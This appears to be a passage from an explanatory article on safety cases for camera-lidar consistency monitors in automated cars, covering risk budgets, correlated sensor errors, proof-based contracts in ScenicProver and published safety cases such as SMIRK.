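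Engineers should measure reaction time in the complete car as it drives, by feeding false detections into one channel, because a test of the monitor alone would leave out the time that the networks and brakes need. The software tests should include a frozen camera and two empty detection lists, since a monitor can pass every ordinary test and still treat missing data as agreement.

**Service and updates.** Under AMLAS, engineers keep a log of the assumptions behind a deployment and monitor whether they still hold. For the car in this example, one entry might be that the sensors' clocks differ by less than 10 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a 10-millisecond offset shifts a stationary object's apparent position by 14 centimetres in the direction of travel, and the tolerance has to allow for that shift.

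Even installing an unchanged model can alter its behaviour. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car computer that needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely. The engineers then have to repeat the verification on that computer, and they have to repeat the deployment stage for every later update. For a consistency monitor, this means testing both networks together even if only one has changed.

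Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that an outside supplier may update a model without the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume the assessed version stays in use. A manufacturer that buys its camera network would need a contract that prevents such updates. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing the safety argument alongside the vehicle from the earliest stages and maintaining it afterwards. This would make it easier to see which claims an update affects.

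### A risk budget

Suppose, for illustration, that perception makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and the target is one undetected dangerous error per 10 million hours. The monitor may then miss at most 1 dangerous error in 10,000.

The misses have two sources. Some errors affect both sensors in the same way, so no comparison can reveal them. The monitor may also miss errors that affect only one sensor, for example because the tolerance is too wide. If $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous errors, $s$ the share that both sensors make, and $m$ the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses, the rate of undetected errors is

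$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,].$$

If 1% of the errors are shared, even a monitor that catches all the others ($m = 0$) leaves one undetected error per 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. Better code or a tighter tolerance can't lower that rate, because they change only $m$.

The manufacturer could make perception a hundred times better, with one dangerous error per 100,000 hours and the same shared portion. It could instead reduce the shared portion from 1% to 0.01%, or add a third channel that catches 99% of the errors the first two share, which are likely to be the hardest ones. Each option would only just meet the target and leave nothing for $m$.

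A shared portion of 1% is also optimistic for current detectors. By Cao and colleagues' strict measure, the lidar detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. Many of those misses would not endanger anyone, but the manufacturer would need evidence to show how many.

The budget covers only errors the monitor fails to detect, so the response to an alarm needs a separate one. If the fallback fails in one of every 10,000 real emergencies, it adds another dangerous failure per 10 million hours, as many as the target allows for undetected errors. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous errors would take about 30,000 independent dangerous errors without a miss. A credible argument therefore has to combine tests with other evidence.

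### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses contracts to organize the evidence for a safety case. A contract states a guarantee that holds under an assumption. For example, if the car ahead is wide enough, the radar's distance reading is accurate. The tool combines the components' contracts into one for the whole system and records the evidence for each contract.

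The main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within 10 centimetres of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the third is. The camera therefore does not need to be verified wherever the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and the laser both apply.

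| Part of the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| The filter outputs the median of the three readings | Proved |
| The controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proved |
| The parts' contracts together imply that the car keeps its distance | Proved |
| The radar is accurate to 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed |
| The laser is accurate to 10 centimetres without rain or snow | Assumed |
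| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |
| Full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99% | Assumed, with 99.9% confidence |
| The median is accurate in all other conditions | Tested in simulation |

Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the proofs. Both sensor guarantees apply in about 35% of the simulated cases, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. If $A$ is the event that both guarantees apply, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are lower limits on the probability of an accurate distance with and without them, the overall limit is

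$$p = P(A)\,p_1 + (1 - P(A))\,p_2,$$

with $p_1 = 1$ because of the proof. (The tool estimates $P(A)$ from the samples.) This gave at least 95.59% for perception. To add the braking system, the tool subtracts each part's permitted failures: 100% − 4.41% − 1% = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the system as a whole for the same eight hours gave only 91.55%.

The published test counts cast doubt on that improvement. In the whole-system test, perception was accurate in 3,374 of 3,594 valid runs, or 93.9%. That is below the 95.59% minimum from the combined argument for the same simulated conditions, and the gap is too large to be plausibly due to sampling error. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser failed to meet its guarantee, or the two sets of runs differed in some way the study does not mention. The combined argument could not reveal the problem because in it, every case under the guarantees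 counts as a success without being simulated. An assessor should ask for some tests of those cases too.

The other assumptions also limit the result. The simulated camera reports the true distance with a little random noise instead of using a trained network, so it can't overlook a car. The contract covers speeds up to 5.4 metres per second (19 kilometres per hour). Vin and colleagues assume the pieces of evidence are independent, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

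Subtracting permitted failures is safer than multiplying small probabilities because it does not require the parts to fail independently. For the same reason, the result can't be better than the weakest part. A claim that two detectors together miss far less than either one alone still needs evidence about how often both miss at once, which no rule for combining contracts can supply.

The same approach would suit a consistency monitor. The tolerance calculation is already a contract, since it assumes a limit on the lidar's error and guarantees a limit on the camera's error as long as the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers could prove that the guarantee follows from the assumption, test the lidar's limit separately, and keep the proof when they retrain the camera network. Writing such proofs is also getting easier. The braking proofs took a lot of manual work, but in a second example involving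 a drone, the AI tool Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

### Should a monitor earn credit?

Critics can object that nobody can list every way a neural network can fail. The 2021 AMLAS claim about monitoring covers only wrong behaviour that engineers have identified, so an argument that looks complete may omit the failure that matters. Comparing sensors is a good partial answer, because it doesn't require knowing the cause of an error. But it can catch only errors that differ between the sensors, which is why the Apollo monitor raised no alarm when the lidar and the camera both missed the deer.

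The safety case can at least record the remaining doubts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater for the car in this example would be that neither network has learned to recognise a person lying on the road. Engineers then have to refute it with a test, change the design or accept the remaining risk openly. The templates' developers held workshops in which British defence specialists and experts from the United States and Germany looked for such objections. These workshops are useful because the people who built an argument are badly placed to find its gaps.

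Independence is a more serious problem, because even a weak correlation between errors can make the estimated failure probability orders of magnitude too low. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that driverless freight trains could be adequately safe with camera images alone if they combine at least three independent detection modules with two channels each. Its example calculates a module's failure probability by multiplying its channels' classification error probabilities, which is valid only if the channels' errors are independent.

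The best way to handle correlated errors is to measure how often the channels fail together and put the upper confidence limit of that rate into the risk budget, instead of the product of their separate error rates. If there are too few data for that, the manufacturer should claim no more than the better channel achieves alone, which is valid whatever the correlation. It can also add a channel that has no trained network, so that engineers can work out the channel's blind spots from physics and code. All of these options make the claimed risk higher or the car more expensive, which is probably why it is so tempting to assume independence.

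A monitor might also be used to justify weak perception. If the safety case relies on the monitor for safety, the manufacturer could classify the perception network as not safety-relevant (QM in ISO 26262) and test it less. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues from case studies that perception components classified as QM can still cause critical behaviour.

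The risk budget shows why a monitor doesn't excuse weaker perception. If perception made ten times as many errors, the monitor would be allowed to miss only 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the car would need its fallback ten times as often. The monitor also uses the lidar network for its check, so a worse lidar network weakens the monitor. A sensible rule would require each network to meet a minimum performance before the safety case gives the monitor any credit, and would treat a rising alarm rate in service as a defect to investigate. The monitor would then protect people from the errors that remain after good development. None of the road standards discussed here sets such a minimum, so an assessor would have to insist on one.

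### Published safety cases

The most complete public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the system's code and a full AMLAS safety case. The operational design domain covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

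SMIRK uses two sensors to trigger braking, not to raise an alarm when they disagree. The radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A camera network then classifies whether it is a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the combined result is convincing. SMIRK takes no action if the radar detects an object but the camera network does not recognise a pedestrian.

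This choice follows from the hazard analysis. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Borg and colleagues therefore accept a miss rate of up to 7% within 50 metres but allow false detections in at most 0.1% of images. A driverless car would have no driver to brake, so the same disagreement would have to trigger a fallback. Its manufacturer could reuse the structure of SMIRK's safety case, but not its conclusion about what to do when the sensors differ.

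Salvi and colleagues built a smaller safety case for a camera-based detector of stopped cars ahead. They multiplied three figures: a 23% rate of detection errors, a 0.22% chance per frame of meeting a stopped car, and a 100% chance that a miss leads to a crash. The result is a crash probability of about 5 in 10,000 per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames per second.

That figure is far too high to be a realistic crash rate, because the calculation counts every missed frame as a crash. In the scenario, a crash takes 14 missed frames in a row: nine before the car's tracking software loses the object and five more before a collision becomes unavoidable. The calculation errs on the safe side, but a useful safety case would need the measured frequency of 14 consecutive misses. The safety case also assumes that another monitor will keep the car out of the two excluded groups of conditions.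 It doesn't set an acceptable limit and leaves the verdict to a human expert.

There appears to be no public example of a certified consistency monitor that compares trained camera and lidar perception. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, but it covers management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, not a vehicle or a monitor. Without a precedent, the first manufacturer to seek credit for such a monitor will probably have to agree with its assessor on what counts as enough evidence.
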